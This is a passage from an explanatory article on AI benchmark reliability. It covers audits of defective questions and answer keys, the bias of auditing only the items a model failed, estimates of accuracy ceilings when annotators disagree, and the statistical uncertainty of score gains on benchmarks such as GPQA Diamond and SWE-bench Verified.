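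The most thorough of these audits is *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Specialists reworked all 65 test problems, whether or not models had failed them, and a second round of reviewers tried to refute every defect. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer. In the other 64 they found 262 defects, of which 192 caused the tests to reject correct work, 8 let wrong work through, and 62 did neither. Noticing 150 of the 192 takes knowledge of the relevant physics or mathematics, so a proofreader would have missed most of them.

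SciCode's problems consist of several steps, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every step, so one defective step can make a model fail the whole problem. Defects that reject correct work affected 155 of the 287 steps but 58 of the 64 problems. After the corrections, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on single steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems.

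### The bias from auditing only failures

Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks. For two of them, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, physicists checked every question they took on. For the other four, they checked only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a preliminary run, and they attributed 238 of these failures to the benchmark or the grader. Nobody checked the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer.

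The team then removed the 143 questions with faulty text or a faulty answer key and retested the model with a better grader. To separate the effects of these two changes, the table shows the original number of correct answers divided by the number of remaining questions. This is the score that removal alone would produce if all the correct answers were to questions that remained.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Original score | Original correct answers ÷ remaining questions | Corrected score |
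|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 83.0% | 101% | 92.1% |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removing questions explains very little of the gain. The old graders had rejected correct answers written in a different form, and the new one accepted them. The impossible 101% for UGPhysics shows that some of the original correct answers were on questions the team later removed. This can happen because the preliminary run was separate from the scored runs.

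On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 31 points only because the physicists removed questions. Its average number of correct answers per attempt fell from 95.5 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116 in the corrected test. The physicists had removed 86 questions, all from the 98 that the model failed in the preliminary run.

If those 86 questions are defective, it is right to remove them. The removal may even have cost the model some credit, since Ansari and colleagues note that it often gave the correct answer to a question with a wrong key. But some of the 104 questions it passed are probably defective too, and those stayed in. Suppose that *N* questions remain after the audit, the model scores *s* on them, and *d* of the questions it passed are defective. Removing those as well would change the score to

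(*sN* − *d*) / (*N* − *d*)

which is lower than *s* whenever *s* is below 1. With *N* = 116 and *s* = 78.7%, the score would fall to 76.7% if *d* is 10, to 74.2% if *d* is 20, and to 71.2% if *d* is 30. This assumes that the model passes those questions on every attempt. The bias is small for scores close to 100%, such as the one on PRISM-Physics.

Results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, suggest that *d* can be large. Physicists read all 50 questions and found defects in 30. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol gave an accepted answer to 36 of the questions in at least one of four attempts. If the physicists had read only the other 14, they would have missed at least 16 of the 30 defective questions. Many of the defects were unstated assumptions that a model can guess correctly, so the proportion may be lower on the exam. In SciCode, only 6 of the 64 problems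 were free of defects that reject correct work, but one model had originally solved 17, so at least 11 of the problems it solved had such defects.

Auditing only the questions a model failed also makes reviewers' mistakes one-sided. Wrongly calling a failed question defective raises the model's score, and no mistake of the same kind can lower it. The reviewers of these four benchmarks saw the model's answer and an AI-written assessment before they decided, which could have biased them in the model's favour. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, by contrast, reviewers were instructed to sketch a solution before reading the reference answer.

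Choosing which questions to audit by one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. The audit removed defective questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed but kept any that it had passed and a rival had failed. On the physics part of the exam, its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. On CMT-Benchmark, where the selection did not depend on any model's failures, its lead shrank from 7.5 to 2.0 points. Two comparisons are too few to prove that the selection caused the difference, but auditors can avoid the problem by pooling the failures of all the models they want to compare.

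### A benchmark made of failures

The same selection can happen when people build a benchmark. ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images that CLIP, an image-recognition model, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. This was meant to collect difficult images, but a correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on the original ImageNet, for which people have relabelled the whole validation set. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

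Guo relates the two figures by a short formula. If a fraction π of all labels is wrong, a fraction *f* of all images survives the selection, and a fraction *c* of the wrongly labelled ones survives, the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = π*c* / *f*

Here *f* is 3.8%, so *c* is about 21%. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images ended up in the "hard" set, so a wrong label made an image roughly 12 times as likely to be included.

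About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. For the other sources, Guo relied on one annotator, who labelled 200 images without seeing any model's output. Across the whole benchmark, an estimated 36% of the images have a wrong label, or 44% after allowing for errors the annotator missed. The 44% estimate has a wide margin of error, from 36% to 59%.

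Guo also scored models on the ImageNet half in two ways, which shows how much it matters to correct successes as well as failures. The lenient method keeps the old label and also accepts the newly found classes, so a correction can only raise a score. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict method accepts only classes that people found in the image, and it leaves out the 13% of images that contain no ImageNet class. Under this method, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which is within the margin of error. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, but these changes nearly cancelled out because it had almost twice as many successes as errors.

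In free-answer physics, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key by chance, so correcting the answer keys for questions that models passed should matter less than it does for image labels. CMT-Benchmark shows that the same reasoning does not extend to questions with missing information.

### How wrong keys shrink the gap between models

Even if an auditor corrects no model's score, knowing the rate of wrong keys helps in reading the difference between two models. Let *e* be the fraction of wrong keys, and let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the same on questions with right and wrong keys. On a question with a wrong key, the model loses the mark if it answers correctly. If it answers incorrectly, it matches the key with probability *q*. Its expected score is

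(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*q* = *eq* + *a*(1 − *e* − *eq*)

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from another. A true gap of *a*₁ − *a*₂ appears as

(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(1 − *e* − *eq*)

On a four-option test, *q* is 1/3 if a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.033, or 0.867, so a gap of 6 points appears as 5.2. Detecting the smaller gap takes at least a third more questions, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

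Wrong keys do not shrink the share of headroom a better model covers if the ceiling is set correctly. With the wrong keys, two models with true accuracies of 90% and 84% would score 81.3% and 76.1%, and the ceiling would be 90%. The better model would cover 5.2 of the 13.9 points between the weaker model and the ceiling, or 37.5%, the same share as 6 of 16 points without the wrong keys. If the ceiling were left at 100%, the share would fall to 22%.

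The gap does not always shrink by this factor, because *q* can differ between models and wrong keys can cluster on certain questions. If the better model is ahead only on hard questions with wrong keys, the measured gap disappears. Flawed questions can also widen the gap. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.5 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, but its lead was 11.8 points after Zhai and colleagues revised the benchmark. On the revised questions alone, the lead fell from 11.1 points to 1.5. Gemini had matched the flawed questions' keys more often, but we can't tell from the scores whether it had seen the questions before, guessed what the question writers meant or made the same mistakes they did.

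The SciCode corrections widened some gaps between models and narrowed others. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two whole problems to eight. On single steps, Kimi K3's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview fell from 15 points to 5.5. Seed 2.1 Pro dropped from first place to sixth on whole problems. Most of these scores come from one run, so small differences are unreliable. The formula can estimate how much of a gap random key errors would hide, but when the defects are known, it is better to rescore the models.

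### Estimating the defect rate from samples

An auditor who can't read every question can still avoid the bias by reading a random sample of those the model passed. Suppose the physicists had drawn 40 of the 104 accepted exam questions and found 4 defective. That would suggest that about 10 of the 104 were defective, which would lower the score from 78.7% to about 76.6%. The 95% range would be about 4 to 24 defective questions, or a score between 73% and 78%.

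To make a stratified estimate, the auditor divides the questions into groups, or strata, measures the rate of good keys in a random sample from each, and weights each rate by the group's share of the benchmark. If *w*ᵢ is a group's share and *p*ᵢ is its rate of good keys, the overall rate is the sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. The auditor can sample more heavily from groups likely to have many defects without distorting the total, because the weights compensate.

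Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, used this method on a set of recordings from Tamil telephone calls. Each label records whether a speaker has finished or is only pausing, so that a voice assistant can learn when to reply. In 62.3% of the test clips, two sources of evidence about the label agreed, and a human check put the accuracy of those labels at 99.3%. In the disputed 37.7%, the accuracy was 93.5%. The overall estimate is

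0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

An auditor who checked only the disputed clips and applied the result to the whole set would have reported 93.5%. The best model in the study scored 86.1%, so wrong labels did not limit its score.

The estimate depends on 197 clips and one listener. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of *w*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ, where *n*ᵢ is the number of clips checked in group *i*. If the 197 clips were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error would be about one percentage point, and three quarters of the variance would come from the disputed clips. The most efficient split would make nearly two thirds of the checked clips disputed ones.

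The formula doesn't cover mistakes by the listener. Santhoshkumar found three of the human labels to be wrong after all seven AI labelling systems had contradicted them. If the listener and the systems made the same mistake on another clip, a check prompted by disagreement would not have found it.

### Repairing the questions

Once auditors find a defective question, they can correct its answer key, rewrite it or remove it. Xiao and Cai separate repairs by whether the models have to be run again. If only the key or the scoring code changes, auditors can rescore the stored answers. If the question changes, the models need to answer the new version.

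Removing questions is the simplest option, but it can change the subject mix and the difficulty, and it requires recalculating the zero-skill baseline. Repairs preserve more of the test. For CMT-Benchmark, the physicists repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions and removed one. A repair can make a question easier if it gives away part of the reasoning, but a typical repair in CritPt only states which of two common conventions for measuring spin applies. The question had no single answer before, because the conventions lead to energies that differ by a factor of four, and the repair did not change the physics needed to solve it.

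Repaired questions need another audit. In one experiment from the *BenchMarker* study, language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions after receiving a list of the questions' writing flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that the share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but that 56–68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. An automated tool counted these flaws, which concern how the questions are written, not whether the answers are right. Hu and colleagues had a second specialist recheck every correction to SciCode and published the reason for each, so that others can dispute a single change without repeating the whole audit.

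Some defects can be found without an expert. Xiao and Cai searched a benchmark on policy violations for records with identical inputs and opposite labels, and found 60 such groups among its 11,545 strictest test records. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the labels, whichever answers are right, so it can't score above 99.5%. The search takes a few lines of code and no judgement about the policy, but it can't find a wrong label on a record that appears once, so 99.5% is only an upper limit.

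## Estimating a ceiling when experts disagree

Identical records with opposite labels lower a ceiling. Whether disagreement between experts also lowers it depends on why they disagree, so the rate at which experts match the answer key is not always the right ceiling.

Disagreement among experts lowers the ceiling only when a question has no single right answer. When people judge whether a film review is positive overall, 60% may say yes and 40% no without anyone having made a mistake. If the answer key records one reader's judgment, even a perfect system will often fail to match it. But if 40% of chemists get a hard question about a synthesis wrong, that doesn't change the ceiling, because a better chemist can still get it right.

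A 60/40 split looks the same in both cases, and so does an agreement statistic such as kappa. Telling the cases apart requires asking the people in the minority whether they accept the majority's answer after seeing the reasoning for it.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose a task has two labels and the key for each item is the label chosen by one annotator, drawn at random from a large population. Let *p* be the share of that population who would choose the first label. The best a system can do is give the more popular label, which fails to match the key with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Over the whole test,

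lowest possible error = average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Statisticians call the lowest possible error the Bayes error. The best answer fails 10% of the time on an item with *p* = 0.9 and 40% of the time on an item with *p* = 0.6. A test made of these two items has a Bayes error of 25%, so its ceiling is 75%. A model that scores 72% on many such items has achieved 88% of the possible gain over a coin toss.

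The ceiling depends on how the answer key was made. If the key is a majority vote of five annotators, the popular label wins 99.1% of the time on the first item and 68.3% on the second, which raises the ceiling to 83.7%. With a very large panel, the popular label nearly always wins, and the ceiling approaches 100%. A ceiling calculated from *p* is therefore valid only when a single annotator labeled each item in the key.

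### Why a few annotators are not enough

Researchers estimate *p* from the annotators they have and call the estimated share a soft label. With one annotator per item, every soft label is 0 or 1, so the formula gives a lowest possible error of zero, however ambiguous the items are.

More annotators reduce the problem but don't remove it. If three annotators each give the item its more popular label with probability *p* = 0.6, they all agree 28% of the time and split two to one 72% of the time. The smaller share is then either 0 or 1/3, and it averages 24%, compared with the true 40%. The average is too low because the formula always takes the smaller share in the sample, even when that label is the more popular one in the population. The table gives the average estimate for the two-item test.

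| Annotators per item | Estimated lowest error | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| 50 | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Whole population | 25% | 75% |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how large this shortfall can be. With *m* annotators per item, an item contributes at most the smaller of

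*p*(1 − *p*) / (*m* |2*p* − 1|)  and  √(π / 2*m*)

and the shortfall for the test is at most the average of these contributions. The first expression shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* and is tiny unless *p* is close to one half. The second covers the near-ties and shrinks more slowly. For the two-item test with 50 annotators, the limit is 1.3 percentage points, compared with an actual shortfall of about 0.2.

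Since *p* is unknown, they also derived a version that needs only the error rate of an existing model, because the lowest possible error can't be higher than that model's. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which they sorted into animals and everything else. Each of the 10,000 test images had about 50 labels, and a good model had an error rate of 0.05%. The new limit on the shortfall is 0.28 points, compared with 55.7 under an earlier formula.

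The new formula is less useful in this example than it looks. An estimate can't fall below zero, so the shortfall can't exceed the lowest possible error, which is at most 0.05% here. That limit is tighter than the one from either formula. The new formula is more useful for harder tasks. If the best known model has an error rate of 10% and each item has 50 labels, the formula limits the shortfall to about 6.6 points, compared with 10 from the simple argument. The formula doesn't correct the estimate, but an analyst can add the limit to the estimate to get a cautious upper figure for the lowest possible error.

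### When annotators see a different task

Soft labels can also make the estimate too high if the annotators had a harder task than the people who made the key. The CIFAR-10 images came from internet searches for each class name. They were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people filtered out mistakes. The annotators who supplied the 50 labels per image saw only the shrunken versions and were often unsure. When Ushio and colleagues put these labels into the formula, the estimated lowest possible error was higher than the error a real model had already achieved.

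Their remedy is isotonic calibration, which keeps the order of the soft labels but replaces their values. It needs one label per item from the original process. The analyst sorts the items by soft label, then finds the sequence of numbers that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from the original labels. The formula then uses these numbers in place of the soft labels. Here is a made-up example with six items:

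| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Original label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated value | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only items 3 and 4 are out of order, so the method averages their values. The estimated lowest error falls from 26.7% to 16.7%. A real application needs far more items, because the guaranteed accuracy of the estimate improves only with the cube root of their number, so halving the estimate's error takes about eight times as many.

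The guarantee holds if the distorted soft labels rank the items correctly, and random noise in them adds to the error. Calibration in the usual sense is not enough, because it requires only that about 70% of the items given a value of 0.7, for example, have the first label. If half the items are clearly animals and half clearly aren't, giving every item a value of 0.5 meets that requirement, but the estimated lowest error is then 50% when the true figure is zero.

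Ushio and colleagues compared isotonic calibration with nine alternatives. All of them gave far more reasonable results than the raw soft labels on CIFAR-10. But on photographs of clothing, sorting the soft labels into 25 bins still gave an estimate of the lowest possible error well above what a trained model had already achieved. Because nobody knows the true lowest error for real data, the team also added known amounts of label noise and checked whether each estimate rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration ranked in the top three on five of six datasets. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, did so on all six, although it has no comparable guarantee.

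One of the six datasets consists of 32,829 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The soft label is the average reviewer score, and the original label is the accept-or-reject decision. Ushio and colleagues interpret the estimate as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. That reading is doubtful, since it assumes reviewers disagree because the papers have no clear answer. If some reviewers overlooked a flaw, an ideal reviewer would notice it and make fewer errors than estimated.

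### Scoring against all the labels

When annotators legitimately disagree, a benchmark can use the whole distribution of their labels as the answer key. If 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose another, scoring against the majority label gives the same credit to a model that puts 100% on the popular label and to one that splits its probability 60/40. A simple alternative is to score the overlap between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares, adding up the smaller of the two figures for each label. The first model then scores 0.6 and the second scores 1. A perfect score is possible even on ambiguous items, so the ambiguity no longer lowers the ceiling.

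*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) treats such disagreement as a real feature of language and measures it in two ways. "Dissensus" is one minus the share of the most popular label, which is also the lowest possible error on an item with any number of labels. Entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the labels, where *p* is each label's share, also takes the less popular labels into account. A 50/50 split between two labels and a 50/25/25 split among three both have a dissensus of 0.5, but the first has an entropy of 1 bit and the second 1.5.

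Collecting a full distribution of human labels is expensive. ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, has 100 labels per item. Results from Mickus and colleagues suggest that the spread of several models' answers is a poor substitute for human disagreement, though it is much cheaper to collect. They compared two measures of human disagreement with 11 measures of how hard each item was for models. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between 0.18 and 0.44 on one part of ChaosNLI and between −0.02 and 0.25 on another. The measures that did not use the human majority label usually did worst, and these are the only ones available without annotators. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may track human disagreement better.

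Scoring against a distribution also has drawbacks. With five annotators per item, the shares are rough, and a model that predicted the population's true split would still lose points for not matching the sample. The benchmark's designers also have to specify whose opinions count, since another group of annotators might split differently. The method is wrong for a question with one right answer, because it would reward a model for putting 40% probability on the mistake that 40% of the chemists made.

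### The ceiling proposed for GPQA

GPQA is a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. These validators matched the answer key 65% of the time. In a post for NYU, one of the benchmark's creators explains that the team then read the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the validator had admitted or described a mistake. Counting those as matches raises the agreement to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%, which the creator proposes as an estimate of the accuracy ceiling.

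Models have since scored far above 74%. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another leaderboard, had a top score of 95.45% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because the scores have saturated. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* also describes GPQA as clearly saturated. If 74% were the ceiling and guessing the baseline, GPT-6 Astra would have covered 146% of the headroom.

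Part of the explanation is that the figures come from different sets of questions. The 65% and 74% cover all the questions the team collected. The leaderboards use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Artificial Analysis nevertheless gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on these 198 questions. The NYU post kept the two sets apart and put the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%. Its author guessed that few validators had agreed with a wrong answer key by accident, so the true share would be near the top of that range.

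LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, but that is not a ceiling either. Under the selection rule, a question that a validator missed could be in Diamond only if the team had attributed the miss to the validator's own mistake. The missing 18.7% therefore reflects expert errors on questions that have a right answer, and can't be used to estimate the ceiling.

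Even for the full set, 74% was probably too low. That figure comes from counting every unexplained mismatch as a bad question, but validators may not have noticed or mentioned all their mistakes. The budget allowed only about 15 minutes of expert time per check, and a question can fall outside what a specialist in the same subfield knows.

A question can also contain a mistake and still be answerable. One GPQA physics question describes a set of operators as belonging to a quantum state, when they belong to a process that acts on states, and one of its formulas has the wrong coefficient. A physicist told the author that the intended answer was still recognisable because it satisfied the general conditions any such answer must meet. The author predicted that models might exceed the proposed ceiling in a similar way, by learning which mistakes question writers tend to make.

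The best available estimate, which LabIndex attributes to Epoch AI, is that about 8% of Diamond's 198 questions, or 16, are defective. A system that answered the other 182 correctly and guessed on these would score about 94%. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to about 191 correct answers, so it must have matched the answer key on roughly 9 of the 16 doubtful questions, whereas guessing would match 4. Perhaps some of the 16 are answerable, or the model can predict which answers the question writers intended, or the answers were in its training data. We can't tell which from the score alone, but a ceiling between 94% and 100% is much easier to defend than 74%.

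The post suggests narrowing the range by having writers and validators discuss each question to check whether they understood it the same way. This is manageable for 198 questions, and it would also catch cases where two experts agreed for different reasons.

### When every model gives the wrong answer

Models now outscore many experts on such tests, so when every strong model misses a question, the answer key may well be wrong. In the medical exam study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions (3.5%). On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same option.

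The study had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 107 answer keys, plus the keys to 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all twelve models had solved. Claude saw the questions in mixed order, without the models' answers, and chose its own answer before judging each key. A second automated review then tried to defend each key that the first had faulted. The table shows the faults that remained.

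| Questions | Audited | Key faulted | Wrong or outdated | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of faulted keys rose from 13% to 61% when failure was unanimous, so unanimous failure is a useful way to choose questions for review. Most of the faults were not plain errors, though. Many of the unanimous failures came from PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, and some depended on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Readers could reasonably disagree about such a question, so it belongs to the class where the lowest possible error applies.

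Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that the 107 questions put the attainable maximum about 3.5 points below 100%. Their own audit doesn't support this estimate. It found 42 of the 107 keys correct, so a better system could answer those questions, and it found problems with 60 keys that at least one model had matched. Across all the audited questions, 25 keys were wrong or outdated, and a correct system might or might not match another 100. If the audit is right and the remaining questions are sound, the ceiling is between 95.9% and 99.2%. The best model scored 88.3%, so it had room to improve at either end of that range.

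A bigger concern is that the audit may not have been independent, since Claude may share the mistakes of the twelve models it was checking. In the 59 cases where Claude faulted the key and at least eight models had agreed on an answer, Claude gave the same answer as those models 45 times. Its clean result on the 60 control questions is only partly reassuring, because every model could answer them. Detecting shared mistakes would require hard control questions whose keys clinicians had confirmed. No clinician reviewed the faulted keys, but Nananukul and Kejriwal released them so that others could review them.

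In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about questions that every model gets wrong. They tested seven models on five benchmarks and treat agreement on an answer the key marks wrong as a reason to review the key, but not as evidence that the key is wrong. They checked three suspect GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. Of the other two, one was ambiguous and the other listed the same wrong option twice.

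The two studies conflict less than these numbers suggest. Of the three hand-checked questions, only the one with the wrong key was a unanimous failure. The team did not report hand-checking the other question on which all seven models agreed against the key. The medical audit would also have faulted the ambiguous question. In any case, three questions are too few to estimate a rate.

A question that every model misses is more likely to have a bad answer key if the test is easy. Suppose that 3% of keys are bad and that every model misses the same 60% of those questions. If the test is easy and every model misses the same 0.5% of the sound questions, 79% of the unanimous failures have bad keys. If the test is hard and that 0.5% rises to 10%, the figure drops to 16%. Wang and colleagues' flags fit this pattern. They flagged one of 500 questions on MedQA, where the models averaged 95%, but 66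 of 500 on MedXpertQA, where they averaged 49%. Bad keys also lower scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large difference in scores.

In a smaller example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and had people check the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. They found that two of these questions, both from a high-school exam, had wrong answer keys. The other questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the model hadn't seen.

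Checking only the questions that every model fails also misses bad questions that some models pass. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely success on one question goes with success on another. This can reveal questions that weak models pass and good ones miss. An expert reviewed 50 questions flagged by the method and found 16 invalid ones that Vendrow and colleagues' earlier cleaning of the same two benchmarks had missed. The newer study may have found more partly because it also counts questions with grading faults as invalid.

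Such statistics have trouble distinguishing wrong answer keys from questions designed to mislead. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranked 19,164 questions by how suspicious the pattern of models' answers was and flagged the 874 that passed its cutoff. Six of these were among the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it included, slightly fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance. On these six, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on one option that was wrong according to the key. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a well-designed misleading option, and GPQA's writers chose their wrong options to attract people without the relevant expertise.

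A model's answers can also match wrong labels in the answer key. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents whose creators never specified the boundaries between categories. The same labelling mistakes recur in the training and test data, so a model trained on the collection learns them and gives the wrong labels with high confidence. Methods that look for disagreement between the model's output and the label miss these errors, so people have to read the documents to estimate how common they are.

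## Computing the margin and reading scores near the ceiling

There are enough figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to work through a full margin calculation. When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, much more slowly than before. OpenAI did the audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, and its engineers found 82 defective tasks.

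### From a gain to a share of headroom

Suppose that no system can pass any of the 82 defective tasks and that the other 418 are sound. The ceiling is then 418/500, or 83.6%, and the share of headroom is

(80.9 − 74.9) / (83.6 − 74.9) = 6.0 / 8.7 = 69%

With a ceiling of 100%, the same gain is 6.0/25.1, or 24%. Under the first ceiling, progress slowed because the models had almost nothing left to gain, but under this one they still had most of the margin left.

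The weakest assumption is that nobody can pass the defective tasks. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and someone who guesses an unstated requirement, such as a function name, can still pass. If a system that makes no mistakes would pass a fraction *g* of the 82 tasks without having seen the answers, the ceiling in percent is

83.6 + 16.4*g*

The table covers different values of *g* and includes an independent error-rate estimate of 5–10% from *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on how it runs the benchmark.

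| Assumption | Ceiling | Headroom | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 82 tasks can be passed | 83.6 | 8.7 | 69% |
| A quarter can be passed | 87.7 | 12.8 | 47% |
| Epoch AI's higher error rate (10%) | 90.0 | 15.1 | 40% |
| Half can be passed | 91.8 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Epoch AI's lower error rate (5%) | 95.0 | 20.1 | 30% |
| All can be passed | 100.0 | 25.1 | 24% |

It is safer to assume that the other 418 tasks are sound, since o3 had consistently solved the 362 that the engineers did not read. If the engineers missed defects in five of the 56 tasks they read and cleared, the ceiling would be 82.6% and the share would be 78%.

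The calculation also treats the two scores as comparable. They appear to be the developers' own figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. Depending on the other 23, GPT-5's full score could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so the gain could be anywhere from 78% to 64% of the headroom below 83.6%. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where most models run in the same minimal agent software, the two models scored 69.0% and 76.4%. That gain is larger, at 7.4 points, but it is a smaller share of the headroom, at 51%.

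### The uncertainty of the gain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that the authors could have written. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction. This error matters because the bugs in these tasks were fixed years ago, and the score is useful only as evidence of how well a model would do on other programming work. Someone who cared only about these 500 tasks could count just the variation between runs.

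If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.6 points. The gain would then be 6.0 points with an interval from 0.9 to 11.1.

Comparing the models task by task is more precise, because both face the same tasks. If a sample happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the difference changes much less. For each task, subtract the old model's result from the new one's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. If the new model solves *u* tasks that the old one failed and fails *v* that the old one solved, the gain is *d* = (*u* − *v*)/*n*, with a standard error of about

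√( [(*u* + *v*)/*n* − *d*²] / *n* )

Tasks on which the models agree add nothing to *u* + *v*. The published scores correspond to roughly 375 and 405 solved tasks, and one possible split, made up for illustration, is this:

| | New model solves | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 365 | 10 |
| Old model fails | 40 | 85 |

Here *u* + *v* is 50, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the interval runs from 3.3 to 8.7. If the new model had gained 80 tasks and lost 50, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be 2.3 points. Readers can't tell from the two percentages which case applies, so developers have to publish the result for every task, or at least the correlation between the models' results.

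*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick the right dictionary sense of a word in context. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on 4,861 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the interval for the 0.7-point difference is about −0.2 to 1.5. The paired interval is 0.1 to 1.3, which excludes zero. Philippov and colleagues still don't count the difference as real, because they compared three pairs of models and the result is not significant after correcting for that.

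The simple formulas can also understate the uncertainty, because they assume independent questions. In DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several of them. When Miller treated each passage as a group, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so its standard error is probably also higher than the 1.8 points the simple formula gives. Grouping the tasks by project would give only a rough correction, because there are so few projects.

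Repeated attempts at each question reduce the part of the error that comes from a model's random choices. With *K* attempts per question, the smallest true difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level is

2.8 × √( [ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*] / *n* )

ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies across questions, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each model's result varies between attempts. If difficulty is spread evenly and the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 and σ₁² and σ₂² are each 1/6. (Miller's worked example gives ω² as 1/9, apparently an arithmetic slip.) With 500 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 8.1 points with one attempt per question and 4.9 with five. Under these assumptions, a test with one attempt per question would detect a true gain of 6 points only about 55% of the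 time. Many programming tasks are less noisy, since a capable model solves them every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### An interval for the share of headroom

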